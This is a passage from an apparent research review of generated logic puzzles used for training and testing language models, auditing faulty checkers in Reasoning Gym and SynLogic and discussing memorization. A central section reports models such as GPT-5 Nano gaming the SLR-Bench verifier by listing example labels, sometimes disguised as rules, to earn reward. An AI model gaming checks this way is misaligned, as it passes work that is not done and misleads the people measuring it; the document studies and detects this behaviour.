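One classifier may miss regularities that another method can exploit. *JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) generates puzzles that give a paragraph of premises and ask whether a statement is true, false or uncertain. The three answers are about equally common, and the blind baseline is 35.0%. A classifier that saw only word statistics from the paragraph and statement together scored 38.4%, barely above that baseline. One that saw only the statement scored 63.2%. A hand-written rule that checked whether the statement's content appeared in the paragraph, and then looked for negating phrases, scored 71.8%.

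Two features of the generator explain these scores. It takes "true" and "false" statements from the argument in the paragraph. It takes "uncertain" ones from elsewhere, so their content is usually missing from the paragraph. It also wraps nearly all "true" and "false" statements in phrases such as "The claim that ... holds true", but only 37.9% of "uncertain" ones. Word counts for the combined text don't record whether a sentence occurs twice, and the paragraph's words make the phrases around the statement hard to detect.

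### Do current language models use these cues?

There is little evidence from 2025 and 2026. In the most direct test, Chen and colleagues re-scored models on the puzzles where a stronger version of their rule, with access to the generator's symbols, gives the wrong answer. A model that relies on the same cues should do worse on those puzzles.

| Model | All puzzles | "True" and "false" puzzles only | Puzzles where the rule fails |
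|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.8% | 85.1% | 83.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80.9% | 74.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 65.6% | 51.0% | 55.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 64.6% | 47.6% | 49.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the cues inflate the scores of weaker models substantially and that of GPT-5.5 very little. But the mix of answers could also explain most of the drop. Their figures imply that about nine in ten of the puzzles where the rule fails have the answer "true" or "false", and every model they tested does best on "uncertain" puzzles. The middle column is therefore a fairer baseline, and GPT-4o and Llama3-70B score slightly above it where the rule fails. DeepSeek R1 still scores 8 points below it, but on only about 70 puzzles, too few to rule out chance.

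The models' errors also don't fit the cue very well, because a model that followed it would seldom answer "uncertain" when the statement's content appears in the paragraph. But GPT-4o-mini's published scores imply that it gave that answer on more than half of the "true" and "false" puzzles. A habit of answering "uncertain" when it finds no proof would explain this better.

Some results suggest that models use the premises. *Large Language Models Meet Symbolic Provers for Logical Reasoning Evaluation* (2025) reports that removing the general rules from 60 generated puzzles cut the accuracy of GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B by 12 to 23 points. The drop is evidence against the models answering from background knowledge, but they may still have used surface cues, since deleting rules also changes the rule count. Vompa and Tammet tested open models with about 30 billion parameters on SimpleLogic. When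 answering directly, the models fell to chance on LP puzzles of depth 2 or more. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on both RP and LP when it wrote out its reasoning, with no sign of the gap that BERT showed. However, these models were not trained on either collection, so they had little opportunity to learn its cues.

Training on a generator's output gives models a chance to learn its cues. Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a video model on 10,000 questions made with the same templates as one of their benchmarks. The model's score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the improvement did not require the video. In *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026), models trained on generated arithmetic skipped an intermediate step more often when one of the numbers in the problem made the answer easy to guess. Both experiments trained models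 on worked examples or stored answers rather than with RLVR, so they show that models can learn a generator's cues but not how readily models would learn those cues when rewarded for correct answers.

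## Wrong answers and broken checkers in published puzzle collections

Some puzzles have a wrong stored answer or a checker that accepts outputs it should reject. Sileo and colleagues looked for such errors while building Reasoning Core, their collection of 50 generators, and then ran the same audit on two collections that others had published.

One was Reasoning Gym, and the other was SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles built for RLVR. The developers of both had expressed confidence in their checkers. *SynLogic* (2025) states that "all examples can be verified by simple rules", and Stojanovski and colleagues made automatic marking the first design principle of Reasoning Gym. The audit confirmed material defects in nine SynLogic generators and in the 13 of 105 Reasoning Gym tasks mentioned earlier. All of these defects occur on default settings.

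### How the audit worked

To find errors, Sileo and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and later GPT-5.6 review the source code, generated puzzles, stored answers and checkers. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, answer sample puzzles at the two lowest difficulty levels without writing out any reasoning. The puzzles were easy so that errors in them would stand out.

Whenever an answer didn't get full reward, a stronger Claude model examined the case, and then a person examined it and made the final judgment. The researchers reproduced each confirmed failure by hand, reduced it to a minimal example and wrote a test to detect it if it came back.

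The second search could only find errors that lowered Claude Haiku's score. It would miss a checker that gives every answer full marks, which somebody has to find by reading the code or by submitting wrong answers on purpose. It could also miss defects that appear only in harder puzzles.

### Credit for any answer

In Reasoning Gym's `game_of_life_halting` task, the model must determine whether a Game of Life board will come to a halt. The stored answer is the text "True" or "False". The checker converts both the stored answer and the model's output to Python Booleans before comparing them. This conversion turns empty text into false and all other text into true, including the word "False".

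| Stored answer | Model's output | Stored answer as a Boolean | Output as a Boolean | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "False" | "False" | true | true | 1 |
| "False" | "True" | true | true | 1 |
| "False" | "banana" | true | true | 1 |
| "False" | (nothing) | true | false | 0 |

The task is worthless as a test because a model that always answers "banana" scores 100%. It may do less harm in GRPO training, since the model learns nothing from equal rewards. But if the developer also gives a bonus for formatting, that bonus alone would determine which rollouts training reinforces.

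The library's `intermediate_integration` task has a less obvious fault. Its checker differentiates the model's answer and tests whether the result matches the function in the question, which is normally a sound way to mark an integral. But one default question type uses undefined functions that are merely named "sin" and "cos". SymPy, the algebra software behind the task, may be unable to integrate them, in which case the stored answer is just the unsolved integral. Differentiating that integral gives back the original function, so the stored answer passes the check. An output that restated the question might also pass, if the checker could read it. A common test of a generator, confirming that the stored answer gets full marks, would not reveal the problem.

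Besides skipping invalid actions, the checker for `boxnet` (the box-moving task described earlier) runs the agents' actions one after another, so it misses conflicts between them. Suppose that in a single step one agent moves a box to the next square and a second agent moves the same box from there to its target. If both act at once, the box hasn't yet arrived where the second agent needs to pick it up, but a checker that runs the actions in order would let the plan succeed.

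### Credit for a false rule

Reasoning Gym's `syllogism` generator can label an invalid argument as valid. Consider this argument:

- All cats are animals.
- Some animals are dogs.
- Therefore, some cats are dogs.

Both premises are true and the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. "Animals" is the middle term, which appears in both premises and is supposed to connect cats with dogs. But the first premise covers every cat, not every animal, and the second covers only some animals, so the two premises may be about different animals. A traditional rule of logic excludes such arguments by requiring at least one premise to cover everything the middle term refers to.

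The generator omits that rule, though it applies a similar one to the terms in the conclusion. If the conclusion covers every member of a class, a premise must too. The conclusion "Some cats are dogs" doesn't cover all cats or all dogs, so it passes. The generator can then store "valid" as the answer for a well-known fallacy, and a model that answers "invalid" loses the reward.

Several other tasks also have stored answers that contradict the question. The examples in this table are illustrations based on the audit's descriptions.

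| Task | Example | Stored answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| `family_relationships` (Reasoning Gym) | Ana's husband is Ben, and Ben's mother is Carla. What is Ana to Carla? | mother-in-law | daughter-in-law |
| `power_function` (Reasoning Gym) | −2² | 4 | −4 |
| `operation` (SynLogic) | 2 ** 3 ** 2, where ** means "to the power of" | 64 | 512 |
| `rectangle_count` (Reasoning Gym) | Two rectangles whose corners overlap, forming a smaller one | 2 | 3 |
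| `time_intervals` (Reasoning Gym) | 9:00 to 17:00 on one day, with the weekday in parentheses before each time | 0 hours | 8 hours |
| `mahjong_puzzle` (Reasoning Gym) | The hand includes C, C, D and E, and the new card is C | Chi (a run of three) | Peng (three of a kind), which takes priority |
| `boolean_expressions` (SynLogic) | The Great Wall of China is visible from space | true | false, at least to the naked eye |

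Most of the causes are small mistakes. The family task reverses the relationship when one person is a parent of the other's spouse. The powers task stores the value of (−2)² but prints the expression without the parentheses. It also requires scientific notation, while the stored answer is an ordinary decimal. SynLogic's `operation` task evaluates repeated powers from left to right instead of the conventional right to left. It can also apply a custom operation incorrectly, because it doesn't treat an intermediate result such as 2.0 as a whole number. The rectangle task stores the number of rectangles that the generator drew, leaving out any others that their overlapping borders create. The time task deletes everything after the opening parenthesis, including the time of day and the time zone.

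The Mahjong generator chooses the outcome first and then looks for a card that produces it. When it has chosen "Chi", it doesn't check whether the card also makes a Peng. In some other cases it stores "Pass" without checking either rule.

Consistent errors are easier to learn than occasional ones. The family task reverses every relationship of the affected kind, so a model could learn to do the same. The Mahjong error occurs only when the new card fits a rule that the generator didn't check, so the printed rules would still give the right answer on the other puzzles.

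Three more tasks reward a model for answering questions that have no proper answer:

- **`simple_geometry`** (Reasoning Gym) asks for the missing angle of a convex polygon, in which every angle is below 180°. The generator checks only that the missing angle is positive. If three angles of a four-sided shape are 40°, 50° and 60°, the fourth would be 210°, so the shape cannot be convex.
- **`aiw`** (Reasoning Gym) has a template that describes a woman's siblings and then asks about the brother of a man who has no stated connection to that family.
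- **`object_properties`** (SynLogic) describes an exchange in which some objects replace others, giving only the new objects' size and material. The generator also assigns them hidden colours, smells and origins, and later asks about these. The correct answer is that they are unknown.

In the first two tasks, a model can earn the reward by subtracting the angles or by assuming that the man belongs to the family, but it gets no reward for pointing out the contradiction or the missing information. In the third task, a model can only guess the answer.

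### Futoshiki puzzles with random signs

SynLogic's futoshiki generator has one of the clearest defects in the audit, and its effect is easy to calculate. Van Beijnen (2026), in *Futoshiki solving and puzzle design*, defines futoshiki as completing a Latin square (a grid in which each number appears once in every row and column) with inequality signs between neighbouring cells.

A correct generator would fill in the grid and then choose signs to match it. If 3 and 1 are side by side, for example, the sign between them has to be ">". SynLogic's generator also starts with a complete grid, but it then draws each sign at random without looking at the numbers. Neighbouring cells in a Latin square never hold the same number, so exactly one of the two signs is correct, and each draw has a 1/2 chance of picking it. The default number of signs is four, and the draws are independent, so the chance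 that the stored grid satisfies all of them is

(1/2)⁴ = 1/16 = 6.25%

The stored grid therefore breaks at least one of the four signs in about 15 of every 16 puzzles, and it breaks an average of two signs per puzzle. With eight signs, only about 0.4% of stored grids would satisfy them all.

Some of these puzzles still have a solution, because a different grid fits all the signs and given numbers, but others have none. If a checker compares outputs with the stored grid, a model that solves the printed puzzle correctly will usually get no reward. The signs also carry no information about the stored grid, so a model would do better to ignore them and use only the given numbers and the Latin-square rule. If the checker instead tests outputs against the printed rules, correct solutions get the reward, but no output can get it on a puzzle without a solution.

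Two more SynLogic generators can store grids that break their own puzzles' rules. In `star_placement_puzzle`, the stars may not touch, even diagonally. For its default 4-by-4 grid with one star per row and column, the generator always stores the same arrangement:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| ★ | · | · | · |
| · | · | · | ★ |
| · | ★ | · | · |
| · | · | ★ | · |

The two lowest stars touch diagonally. Only two arrangements of four stars satisfy these rules, and this is not one of them. The generator includes a function that checks placements but returns this arrangement without calling it.

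In `calcudoko`, the solver fills a grid so that the numbers in each outlined group, or cage, combine to give a printed target. The generator rounds down when it divides, so a cage containing 3 and 2 gets the target "1 by division". Two numbers have a quotient of 1 only if they are equal, and neighbouring cells in the grid cannot be equal. The generator may also add a leftover cell to a finished cage without updating the target. A cage with 3 and 2 and a target sum of 5 could gain a 4 and still have the target 5.

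### Correct answers that earn nothing

When a stored answer is wrong, a correct solver can lose the reward. In some tasks this is the main effect, because the errors don't follow a simple rule that a model could learn instead of solving the puzzle.

Reasoning Gym's `tsumego` task, for example, asks for a capturing move in Go, where a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The generator sets up a capture, stores the winning move, and then adds another stone at random as a decoy. It then checks that the stored move is still legal, but not that it still captures anything. The checker accepts only the stored move, so a model that finds a different move capturing more stones gets no reward, and the rewarded move may capture none.

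SynLogic's `minesweeper` task asks for every hidden cell that must contain a mine. Its solver uses only the simplest rule: if a number needs as many more mines as it has hidden neighbours, all those neighbours are mines. That misses mines that a player can find by comparing two numbers. For example:

- A cell showing 1 has hidden neighbours A and B, so exactly one of them is a mine.
- A nearby cell showing 2 has hidden neighbours A, B and C, so exactly two of them are mines.
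- C must therefore be a mine.

Neither number satisfies the simple rule, so the solver doesn't find C from them. The stored list may then be incomplete, and a checker that requires an exact match would reject a model that reasoned further than the solver and reward one that stopped at the simple rule. The generator's test for a unique solution doesn't prevent this, because it passes once the solver finds one mine.

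Three other tasks pair the printed puzzle with the answer to a different one. Reasoning Gym's `calendar_arithmetic` prints the same year for both dates when a question about working days spans a new year, so a period from 28 December 2026 to 8 January 2027 would appear to end on 8 January 2026. SynLogic's `time_sequence`, a meeting-scheduling task, sometimes puts one participant in a time zone an hour ahead. It then marks the last hour of the working day as busy instead of shifting that person's appointments by an hour. In SynLogic's `word_sorting_mistake`, the solver must find the first error in a written-out sorting procedure, but in some puzzles the generator alters a word in the list and keeps the old spelling in the procedure.

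### Puzzles with several right answers

Sileo and colleagues excluded puzzles with several right answers from their main counts and listed them separately. The stored answer to each of these puzzles is one of the right ones.

They list ten SynLogic generators that don't ensure a unique solution, including `skyscraper_puzzle`, `numbrix` and `campsite`. They note that a checker can generally test other solutions against the rules, as the Sudoku checker described earlier does. These puzzles are still a problem for a developer who trains a model to reproduce the stored answer.

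The audit lists six such tasks in Reasoning Gym, including `codeio`, `survo`, `sentence_reordering` and `needle_haystack`, where the library's own checkers reject correct alternatives. In some `codeio` puzzles, a model has to find an input that makes a program produce a given output. If the program squares a number and the output is 4, both 2 and −2 are correct. The checker never runs the program on the model's input, so it accepts only the stored input. In `survo`, a number-grid puzzle, the checker compares the output cell by cell with one stored grid. The `sentence_reordering` task has a similar problem because a set of scrambled words can sometimes form two sentences, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog".

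The other two fit this description only partly. The `letter_jumble` task also removes punctuation that should be kept according to its prompt. In `caesar_cipher`, the model has to decode text in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places through the alphabet, but the prompt doesn't include the number. Any number would produce some text, but few solvers would be misled, because the stored answer is the version in English.

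These rejections affect a model in training the same way other false negatives do. Adding these six tasks to the 13 would bring Reasoning Gym's total to 19 of 105, or 18%.

*Codeio misleading prompts*, a bug report by the user RawthiL, describes another problem with `codeio`. The prompt for a puzzle about adding two musical tones asks for a JSON object, a format that pairs names with values. The checker gave full marks to the plain list [0, 11, 91], which isn't a JSON object, and no marks to a model's answer that had the same three numbers in a JSON object. The model's answer was also flawed, because it didn't use the exact name that the prompt required.

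### How far to trust the counts

Sileo and colleagues warn against using the audit to rank the collections. They were auditing rivals to their own library, Reasoning Core, and knew whose code they were reviewing. They had also corrected Reasoning Core repeatedly during development, until they found no more material defects, but examined the other two collections only after those were published. Early versions of Reasoning Core had similar faults, including places where Python's arithmetic differed from ordinary mathematical notation.

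These limits affect the totals more than the individual findings. A rival has a reason to look hard for errors and to count doubtful ones. A few entries are debatable. For instance, the geometry task's arithmetic is right even when the polygon is impossible. But anyone can confirm most of the defects by reading the code or submitting a wrong answer.

The totals could also be too low, because the audit set aside puzzles with several answers and counted only defects that occur on default settings. The limit to default settings excluded a fault in the extended mode of SynLogic's `web_of_lies`, a puzzle about liars and truth-tellers. When the statement "at least one person tells the truth" has to be false, the generator prints "at least one person lies" instead of the correct negation, "everyone lies". The original statement and the printed one are both true of a group with one liar and one truth-teller.

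The findings apply to commit 49b0713 of Reasoning Gym and commit d8c527f of SynLogic. The maintainers may have changed either library since, so a developer who plans to use an affected task should test the version they have installed.

Similar errors also occur outside puzzle collections. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark for AI agents, the official checkers for 27 of 82 audited tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one.

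A defect in a shared library can also spread to other projects. Reasoning Gym's documentation, by Stojanovski and colleagues, lists projects from NVIDIA, Meta, Apple and Prime Intellect that build on it, though some may not use the affected tasks. Apple's *Multilingual Reasoning Gym* (2026) offers 94 of the tasks in 14 languages. If it started from the same 105 tasks, it left out only 11, so it includes at least two of the 13 that the audit found defective, though its developers may have corrected them. Native speakers checked the translations in 11 of the languages, but checking translations doesn't correct a faulty solver or checker.

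## Listing the examples instead of finding the rule

The errors in the previous section were mistakes in code. A checker that works as designed can also accept answers that don't solve the task, if it tests less than the task requires. This happens easily when the task is to find a general rule, since the checker may have only a few examples to test the rule on.

*SLR* (Helff, Omar and colleagues, 2025) introduced SLR-Bench, a collection of 19,000 puzzles of this kind. Each puzzle describes some trains and gives the direction of each one, east or west. The model has to write a rule, in the programming language Prolog, that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car".

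The generator first picks a rule and then uses it to label randomly drawn trains, so every puzzle has at least one answer. It stops when it has equal numbers of trains going each way. The 20 difficulty levels range from two trains and a rule with one condition to 32 trains and a rule with five.

Many different rules can be right, so the checker runs the output as a program instead of comparing it with the stored rule. It gives full marks if the program implies that every eastbound train goes east and doesn't imply this for any westbound train. This avoids the fault of the `codeio` and `survo` checkers, which reject correct answers that differ from the stored one.

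### Two trains

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found that some models pass this check without finding a rule. They illustrate the problem with two trains:

- train0 has one car, car0, which is red. It goes east.
- train1 has one car, car1, which is blue. It goes west.

The intended answer is:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

In Prolog, `:-` means "if", a comma means "and", and a capital letter stands for any object. The line therefore says that any train goes east if it has a red car. The shortcut is:

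`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

This only repeats the labels given in the puzzle, but it labels both trains correctly, so the checker accepts it. On one larger puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini listed the eastbound trains in this way, from train0 to train9. GPT-5 gave a disguised list on another:

`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0_1); ... ; has_car(T,car10_1).`

A semicolon means "or". The line is written as a rule, but each car belongs to only one train, so listing the cars in effect lists the trains.

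### Renaming the objects

Helff and colleagues introduced isomorphic perturbation testing to detect such lists. They rename every train and car, keep attributes such as colour and length unchanged, and test the same output on the renamed puzzle. In the example, train0 and car0 become t1 and c1, and train1 and car1 become t2 and c2.

| Output | Original names | New names |
|---|---|---|
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` | accepted | accepted |
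| `eastbound(train0).` | accepted | rejected |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` | accepted | rejected |
| `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,blue).` | rejected | rejected |

The first output still passes with the new names because c1 is red and c2 isn't. The two lists fail because they don't mention t1 or c1. An output counts as a shortcut if it passes with the original names and fails with the new ones. Most other perturbation tests give the model a changed puzzle to solve, but this one changes only how the output is marked, so it needs just one output per puzzle.

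An output that still works after the trains are renamed may only list the examples. Suppose the real rule is "has a red car", and one eastbound train has a short red car while the other has a long red car with three wheels. A model could answer "has a short red car, or a long red car with three wheels". This describes each train separately without naming it, and would be wrong about a train whose only red car is long and has two wheels. *Hypothesis Frontier* (Batzoglou, 2026) reports that on a similar benchmark, language models often write bloated formulas that split the examples into separate cases.

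Testing the output on new trains would expose many of these formulas, and Batzoglou scores formulas on new examples for this reason. But this can penalize a reasonable answer when the puzzle has few examples. In the two-train puzzle, "has a red car" and "has a car that isn't blue" fit equally well, but they give different results for a train with a green car and no red one. A language model could also judge the output. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking in programming, such a judge was highly effective in clear cases, and extra hidden tests improved detection very little.

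### When models fall back on lists

Helff and colleagues gave each model 1,000 puzzles, 50 from each level, and took one output per puzzle. They tested GPT-5 Mini at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much reasoning the model does before answering.

| GPT-5 Mini's reasoning effort | Real rules at levels 11–20 | Shortcuts at all levels | Share of failures at levels 11–20 that were shortcuts |
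|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| Medium | 37% | 32 | 10% |
| High | 59% | 83 | 40% |

The last column counts every puzzle without a real rule as a failure. Adding up the paper's per-model counts gives 41 shortcuts at levels 1–10 and 459 at levels 11–20. The paper's text instead gives totals of 40 and 458, along with 84 shortcuts for GPT-5 Mini at high effort.

GPT-5 Nano, a smaller model, produced 368 of the 500 shortcuts. The other models produced 4 at the lower levels and 128 at the higher ones, so the increase with difficulty doesn't depend on one model. But models also fail more often on harder puzzles, so they have more chances to write a list. When GPT-5 Nano failed to find a real rule, it gave a list 57% of the time at levels 6–10, 67% at levels 11–15 and 76% at levels 16–20. For GPT-5 Mini at medium effort, the share was 11% at levels 11–15 and 9% at levels 16–20. The higher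 failure rate therefore explains more of the increase than any change in how often models write a list after failing.

The effect of reasoning effort on GPT-5 Mini is harder to explain this way, because the model failed less often at high effort but still wrote more lists. At low effort it may give a wrong rule without testing it, while at high effort it may find that none of its rules fits and list the examples instead. This is a guess, and the trend doesn't hold for every model. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, published by the Darmstadt research group behind the benchmark, gives 70, 368 and 325 shortcuts for GPT-5 Nano at low, medium and high effort. For GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, the counts are 4, 57 and 11.

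Counting lists as correct can seriously distort a ranking. GPT-5 Nano found real rules for 47% of the puzzles and GPT-5 for 82%, but if lists counted, GPT-5 Nano would score 84%, ahead of GPT-5. The original SLR-Bench leaderboard seems not to have this problem. It gives GPT-5 Nano 10% at levels 11–15 and 2% at levels 16–20, apparently for the same outputs, since the reported cost matches to the cent. With credit for lists, both scores would have been above 70%.

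### Is RLVR the cause?

None of the models that Helff and colleagues classed as trained without RLVR produced a shortcut. These included GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, the chat version of GPT-5 and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. The researchers conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR.

The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. The models also differ in size, age, training data and how long they reason, and the labels for OpenAI's models are presumptions about how the company trained them. The label for Ministral 3 looks wrong, because the first stage of its reasoning training sounds like RLVR. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes training the reasoning models with GRPO on question-answer pairs in mathematics, code and visual reasoning, followed by a second stage in which a language model scored the outputs.

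The two larger Ministral models also produced few outputs that could have been passing lists. Only 50% of the 14-billion-parameter model's 1,000 outputs were valid Prolog, and 47% were real rules, so at most about 30 could have been lists that passed. GPT-4o is better evidence because all its outputs were valid and it failed to find a real rule for almost 700 puzzles, yet it never passed with a list.

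Some models trained with RLVR also produced no shortcuts, including two sizes of OLMo-3, an open model whose developers publish their training methods. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but more RLVR, produced 13 shortcuts. This comparison is closer than one between different companies' models, but it involves only one pair of models, and they also differed in ability. The newer model found real rules for only 81% of the puzzles at levels 1–5, compared with 99% for the older model.

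The undated leaderboard covers 56 combinations of model and reasoning effort, and 30 of them have no shortcuts. GPT-5.4 Mini, GLM-4.7, Kimi-K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are among the newer models with none. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy is 81%, close to GPT-5's. Nemotron-3 120B also has no shortcuts, although NVIDIA trained it with RLVR on generated puzzles. OpenAI's models account for 1,111 of the leaderboard's 1,143 shortcuts, or 97%. Most of those come from its smaller reasoning models, including 140 from o3 Mini.

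RLVR alone is therefore not enough to produce the habit. Something specific to OpenAI's training, such as its tasks or checkers, could be responsible. Model families may also differ in how easily they pick up such habits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, after fine-tuning, GPT-OSS models generalized cheating to new coding problems much more readily than Qwen 3 models did.

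### The same model trained with two checkers

A training experiment by Helff and colleagues avoids these confounds. They started from Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO, a version of OLMo-3 7B from before its RLVR stage, and trained two copies on SLR-Bench. The runs differed only in the checker that determined the reward, which used the original names in one run and the renamed puzzles in the other. Each run lasted about 500 steps, and they tracked both scores throughout, each out of 10.

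In the run with the original names, the training reward and the score on renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. The training reward then kept climbing while the other score levelled off, leaving a gap of about 3.5 points by the end. If each output earned either 0 or 10, about 35% of outputs were passing without a real rule. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero.

The group-relative advantage described earlier suggests how this could happen. Suppose that none of eight rollouts finds the rule for a hard puzzle, but one of them lists the eastbound trains. With the original names, only that rollout earns the reward, so it gets an advantage of +2.65, but with the new names, all eight score zero and the model learns nothing from the puzzle. Copying the names is about equally easy at every level, so once lists are common, they can earn the reward on puzzles far too hard for the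 model to solve.

Both runs used RLVR, so the choice of checker made the difference. The experiment is good evidence that training against a check on examples can teach a model to list them. It doesn't show where GPT-5 Nano or o3 Mini learned to list examples, because outsiders don't know which tasks and checkers OpenAI used.

The experiment also used only one run per checker, on one fairly small model. A gap this large and lasting is unlikely to come from the random seed, though it might appear earlier or later in another run. Helff and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently and that all their evidence comes from puzzles about trains. A later section describes experiments that trained models on different tasks with different checker errors.

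SLR-Bench now includes both checkers. According to AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, the `validation_program` field holds the version with new names, and `validation_program_shortcuts` holds the one that accepts lists.

### Misreading or gaming?

A model that lists the examples might have misunderstood the question. The SLR-Bench prompt requires a rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body` that is true of every eastbound train in the puzzle and false of every westbound one. The rule can use only the listed predicates (such as `has_car` and `car_color`) and should have as few conditions as possible.

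A plain list doesn't have the required form, although it is as short as possible in the sense that it has no conditions. The disguised list has the right form, uses an allowed predicate and labels every train correctly. The only request it doesn't meet is for a short rule. The prompt doesn't require the rule to work for other trains, so someone who reads it very literally could defend the disguised list as a clumsy but valid answer.

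However, misreading the instructions doesn't explain why the lists appear mostly on harder puzzles. At high effort, GPT-5 Mini gave real rules for nearly all of the 500 puzzles at levels 1–10 and a list for only one. At levels 11–20, with the same instructions, it gave 82 lists. If it had misread the instructions, it should have given lists on the easy puzzles too. It seems much more likely that the model interpreted the instructions correctly and gave a list when it couldn't find a rule.

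The hard puzzles do have real answers. *ReaComp* (2026) describes a rule-searching program that solves 30–50% of the puzzles at levels 16–20. A model that fails to find the rule can report the failure or offer its best attempt, but this checker would reward neither.

Whether the fallback counts as gaming depends partly on the definition. In the training experiment, the training reward rose while the score for real rules stayed flat. That is reward hacking in the sense used here, regardless of what the model understood about the task.

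The evidence for intent is weaker for the released models. Helff and colleagues suggest that larger models use lists as a deliberate fallback, and that the disguised form of these lists is a sign of pressure to conceal the trick. But a model that listed the examples while following the required format would produce the same output. The researchers had no access to the reasoning of the GPT-5 models, and they note that their test can't show whether a model explicitly reasons about the strategy.

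Very small models such as Llama-3.2-1B also hard-coded names, but Helff, Omar and colleagues attributed this to a failure to turn examples into general statements rather than to shortcuts. Those models copied names from the prompt without solving the puzzle, whereas GPT-5 Nano's lists labelled every train correctly.

One way to separate the explanations would be to state in the prompt that the rule must still work if the trains and cars have different names. A model that listed the examples because it read the task literally should then stop. If it kept listing them on hard puzzles, misreading would be a much less plausible explanation.

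## Memorizing puzzles and learning to solve them

The models in the previous section copied names and labels from the prompt. A model can also bring answers with it from training, which is the problem that generated puzzles are supposed to remove. Whether they do depends on what the model has retained. There are three possibilities:

- It may retain an instance, meaning one particular puzzle and its answer. It then answers "Zoey is a fool, and Riley is a sage" whenever it sees those two people's statements.
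- It may retain a template and the answer that usually goes with it, such as "knave" for a speaker who joins two claims with "and".
- It may retain a solution procedure, such as assuming a role for one person, following the consequences and rejecting any contradiction.

A model can't solve new puzzles by recalling individual puzzles it has memorized, but it can still use memorized templates if the new puzzles come from the same generator, which reuses them. A model that has learned a solving procedure should also be able to solve puzzles of a different size or from a different generator.

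### How soon a generator repeats itself

Suppose a generator has M equally likely puzzles and a developer draws n of them for training. The chance that a newly drawn test puzzle was also in the training set is

1 − (1 − 1/M)^n

The table gives this chance for 1,000 training puzzles.

| Distinct puzzles (M) | Chance that a test puzzle is a repeat |
|---|---|
| 14 | more than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
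| 10,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

The first row shows the small two-person generator described earlier. The eight-person setting of Xie and colleagues is at the other extreme, with about 3 × 10²³ uniquely solvable puzzles. Even after a million training puzzles, the chance that a new puzzle in that setting repeats one of them would be about 3 in 10¹⁸.

Real generators repeat puzzles sooner than the formula predicts because their puzzles are not equally likely. If a generator picks each kind of statement equally often, statements of the simplest kinds recur most because those kinds have the fewest variants. Repeats can also be hard to spot when only the names change, such as from Zoey and Riley to Ana and Ben. Researchers who use generated puzzles often remove duplicates, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did for prompts from SynLogic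 and a similar collection, but comparing only the text would miss a renamed puzzle.

### A score for memorization

Xie and colleagues tested how much models memorize by training them on fixed sets of puzzles. They used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on 1,000 puzzles for each size from three to eight people. They trained Llama3-8B for 50 passes through its puzzles and GPT-4o-mini for 5. Some runs used only the answers, and others included step-by-step solutions written by a program. After training, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its three- and five-person training puzzles.

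To find out how much of this was memory, the researchers added a perturber to their generator and solver. It replaces one person's statement, or part of one, and keeps the change only if the new puzzle has a different solution, so a model that repeats the old answer gets the new puzzle wrong. For example, Riley's original statement was "Zoey is a sage or Riley is a sage." If "or" becomes "and", the only solution is that Zoey is a sage and Riley is a fool, the reverse of the original answer.

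The memorization score is the share of all puzzles that a model solves in the original version but not after the change:

score = (correct − still correct after the change) / total

If a model solves 950 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 500 of those 950 after the change, its score is (950 − 500)/1,000 = 0.45. A low score means little by itself, because a model that solves nothing scores zero.

Careless reasoning also raises the score. Suppose a model has memorized nothing and solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability p. It then solves the original and fails the changed one with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. On eight-person training puzzles, Xie and colleagues found scores of about 0.5, too high for careless reasoning alone to explain unless the changes also made the puzzles harder. The fine-tuned models also generally scored higher on training puzzles than on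 unseen ones, as expected if they had memorized some of them.

Memorization scores were lower when the researchers changed only the wording, for example by using unusual names or reordering the statements. They take this as a sign that the models understood the rephrased puzzles. But these changes leave the answer the same, so a model could also solve a rephrased puzzle by recognizing the original and recalling its answer.

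Rewording the puzzle so that knights always lie and knaves always tell the truth reduced accuracy to nearly zero and raised Llama3-8B's memorization score to about 0.8. Xie and colleagues suggest that the models kept treating knights as truthful whatever the puzzle said. If so, this failure is stronger evidence that the models rely on the usual meaning of the word "knight" than that they remember particular puzzles.

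### Learning to solve while memorizing

The same models also became more accurate on unseen puzzles during fine-tuning, and training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on the other sizes. Memorized answers to three-person puzzles don't help with a five-person puzzle, so the models must have learned something more general.

The clearest evidence comes from the largest run, in which Xie and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 eight-person puzzles, showing it only the answers. It then solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles, up from almost none. Guessing all eight roles at random would succeed once in 256 tries, and the training set contained a tiny fraction of the 10²⁴ possible puzzles. Template cues could explain part of the gain, because the test puzzles came from the same generator, but cues that predicted each person's role with 75% accuracy would solve only 10%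 of eight-person puzzles.

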